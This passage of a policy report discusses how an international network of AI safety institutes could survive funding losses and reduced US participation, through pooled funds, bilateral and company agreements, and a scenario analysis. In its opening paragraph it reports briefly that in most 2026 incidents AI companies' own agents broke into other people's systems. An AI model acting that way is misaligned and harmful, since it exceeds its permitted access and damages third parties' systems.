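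Thurnherr expected her scheme to need frequent changes, and events in 2026 have exposed two weaknesses. She treated Britain and the United States as similarly well placed, but the White House then restricted Britain's access. She also discussed attacks on AI companies, whereas in most of the 2026 incidents the companies' own AI agents broke into other people's systems. Her two questions can still help with those cases. Members could widely share a short first notice, like the one suggested for the channel between Washington and Beijing, and give the technical details only to the victim and a few others.

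### Money that outlasts one donor

Pooled funding, in which several governments pay into one account and decide together how to spend it, can keep a project going when a donor's priorities change. So can multi-year funding, in which each donor promises money for more than one budget cycle.

South Korea's four-year promise at the network's launch is the closest the members have to a long-term commitment. Adan and colleagues show why having many donors isn't enough. All twelve African AI evaluation projects they studied relied on temporary resources. The team behind IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages, used computing power from five short-term sources and had to apply to each separately. The project might have survived losing one source, but none of the five guaranteed that the team could test the next generation of models.

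A common fund could cap each member's contribution. If it spent $5 million a year and no member supplied more than 20%, one departure would cost it at most $1 million a year, and a reserve of that size would give the others a year to replace the money. Even a small fund could pay for translators, repairs to shared software and computing power for Kenya. But a government would have less control over money in the fund than over its own grants, and parliaments often won't commit funds beyond the current budget. Someone would also have to host and audit the account.

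### Agreements between two governments

If the network stalls, pairs of institutes can keep working under separate agreements. Britain and the United States signed the first of these on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a summary of the memorandum, the institutes intended to:

- develop a shared approach to testing models
- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model
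- explore staff exchanges
- share information across all their work, within the limits of national law and their contracts.

The November 2024 pilot, which Singapore joined, matches the promise of a joint test. By January 2025 both governments that had signed the memorandum were out of office, but their successors kept the partnership and changed its content. In September 2025 they included it in a broader technology agreement, which the White House published as *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*. The institutes' "shared mission" was now to promote "secure AI innovation", partly through standards and better measurement methods.

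A year later the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI. The agreement had survived two changes of government but didn't prevent this change of policy. An agreement with the United States is therefore a useful fallback if the network fails, unless the United States caused the failure.

Agreements among the other members suit that case better. Ministers signed one between the British and Australian institutes in Canberra on 25 May 2026. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the institutes will share research and information on what the most advanced models can do, and may exchange staff.

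A network of *n* members needs *n(n − 1) ÷ 2* agreements to link every pair, which is 45 for ten members and still 36 without the United States. Small institutes can't manage that many. If everyone instead signed with Britain alone, eight agreements would connect the nine members other than the United States, but the network would then depend on Britain.

### Agreements with companies

A government can also make an agreement directly with a company, so that it does not have to wait for the US centre to share information. Co-founder Benjamin Mann signed one for Anthropic on 13 October 2026, and Chng Kai Fong, the top official at the digital development ministry, signed for Singapore. The agreement covers safety, model evaluation, AI adoption and incident response, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*.

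The agreement gives Singapore no priority access to models before their commercial release. The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore* also reports that Anthropic promised to tell governments about worrying incidents "as quickly as we responsibly can", which sets no deadline. The Straits Times notes that Singaporean organisations can apply for access to models already on the market to test their own cyber defences. That week Anthropic and Singapore's institute held a session to teach government and civil society experts how to evaluate models. This training is perhaps the most durable benefit, because the experts will keep their skills whatever the US government decides.

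At least six of the network's ten members now have some arrangement with Anthropic. The Australian Government (2026) published its memorandum with the company on 1 April. According to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026), Anthropic will share findings about new abilities and risks and take part in joint evaluations, as it does with the American, British and Japanese institutes. Anthropic signed its Japanese agreement when it opened an office in Tokyo. If the US centre stopped sharing results, these governments could still ask the company.

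However, the members would all be asking the same American company, which offers little protection, as events in June 2026 show. Singapore's media regulator and Microsoft agreed on 12 June to develop ways of testing AI models together, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*. On the same day, the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. Five days later, with the ban still in force, Anthropic (2026) announced a safety agreement with South Korea's science ministry.

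Singapore also has agreements or projects with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Working with several companies protects Singapore if one loses interest, but the US government can restrict them all. Mann said Anthropic was working to run its most advanced models "on soil" in Singapore. Even then, Singapore would still depend on the US government, because the June order covered foreign nationals wherever they were.

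Agreements with companies can also create conflicts of interest. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, is a major investor in Anthropic, and more than 1,500 of the government's technical staff use Anthropic's coding tool. These ties don't show that Singapore's testers would be lenient with the company, but a network that relied on their results would have reason to ask a second institute to check those results.

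### Terms for doing less and coming back

The network's mission statement lets members share what they consider appropriate, but no AI network has published terms for partial participation. Members could tell the coordinator each year which tests they will join, which kinds of results they will share and when they will review those decisions. If the US centre had done this in 2025, the other members and the public would know why it missed the July test.

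The same terms could make it easier for an absent institute to return. The coordinator would keep the documents the institute had missed, and the institute would repeat a standard test before rejoining. The test matters because institutes can get different scores for the same model, as the first pilot showed.

This design gives a reluctant government a respectable way to do less, and other governments may follow its example. Members could respond by sharing unpublished results only with institutes that share their own. But a strict rule would hurt Kenya, which has few results to offer, and might push a half-committed United States out. A fairer rule would withhold results only from institutes that have their own and refuse to share them.

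### If the United States stopped sharing unpublished results

Suppose that in January 2027 the US centre stops giving other institutes its unpublished results. It remains a listed member and still attends meetings, and the White House lets companies keep giving UK AISI their new models. The public record doesn't show how much the centre now shares in confidence, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The entries in this table are judgements.

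| Time | Without the designs | With the designs | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | Members keep writing guides and probably don't notice | The coordinator sees that an expected American report is missing and asks why | High |
| Six months | Britain still learns about new models from companies; most other members know little beyond what companies and UK AISI publish | Deputies have repeated the main tests on downloadable models, and a few allies compare unpublished results | Medium |
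| Two years | Staff have moved on, and members struggle to compare their results with American ones | Nine members run regular joint tests, and the US centre can return after a standard check | Low |

In the first week, the designs mainly help members notice the problem, but can't recreate an American result that nobody else has seen. If that result was an urgent warning, the harm may already have happened.

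After six months, downloadable models would make up for part of the loss. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. So a member with Inspect and enough hardware could study roughly the hacking abilities the Americans were testing when they stopped sharing. But the closed models would have improved in the meantime, and the institute's finding may not hold for biology or other subjects.

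Confidence is lowest at two years because much depends on whether the deputies have had real practice. Timing also matters because Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a new administration that wanted to cooperate could send its testers back within weeks if the network had kept its files and standard tests. Without them, the two sides might first spend months working out why their scores differed.

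The second column looks much less encouraging if the White House also renews its request that companies withhold models from Britain. Members could still write guides, test downloadable models and keep their skills, but possibly nobody outside the United States would see the best closed models before release. As the worked example of a common dependency showed, adding institutes doesn't restore access when they all need the same permission and it is withheld.

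### Is it better to keep the Americans engaged?

Some people would put the effort into Washington instead. Institutes are short of experts, and when two teams run the same test, they have less time to study other dangers. According to AISI, France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start by asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. A deputy that repeats another institute's work will often have no good answer to those questions.

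Persuasion has also worked. UK AISI regained its access in October 2026 after Narayan, Britain's AI minister, lobbied the Trump administration. Deputies and spare copies could not have restored that access. The Straits Times described the reversal as a sign of a softer American line on international AI safety work, which would be another reason to keep talking to the United States. Even a well-organised group of middle powers would have far less computing power than the United States.

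Spreading authority also has drawbacks. Rost counts redundancy and the absence of a single point of failure as signs of a resilient institution, but also describes American courts, where each state chooses its own software for predicting reoffending. No single failure can bring down the whole system, but nobody monitors the tools across states or shares data on how well they work.

How strong the staffing objection is depends on how much work is duplicated. Suppose that a task needs ten people, that rebuilding a lost team would take ten staff-years, and that a deputy which makes the rebuilding unnecessary needs one person. On staff time alone:

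*A deputy pays for itself if the yearly chance of losing the lead > yearly cost of the deputy ÷ cost of rebuilding = 1 ÷ 10 = 10%*

A full second team of ten would be worthwhile only if the network were certain to lose the lead every year. With these invented numbers, the objection holds against full duplication but not against a small deputy role. Counting the dangers that members would miss while they rebuilt the team, which the formula leaves out, would strengthen the case for a deputy.

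Persuasion has also had mixed results. Britain lobbied against the June export controls too, but got no exemption. The October reversal restored UK AISI's access, but there is no public sign that it helped the institutes of Kenya or South Korea.

The two approaches also compete less than the objection implies, because they mostly need different people. Ministers and diplomats persuade the White House, while engineers store data and maintain software, so keeping a spare copy of a test takes no time from Britain's negotiators. Training deputies involves a harder choice, because the experienced testers who would train them are often the same people whose findings give Washington a reason to keep Britain involved.
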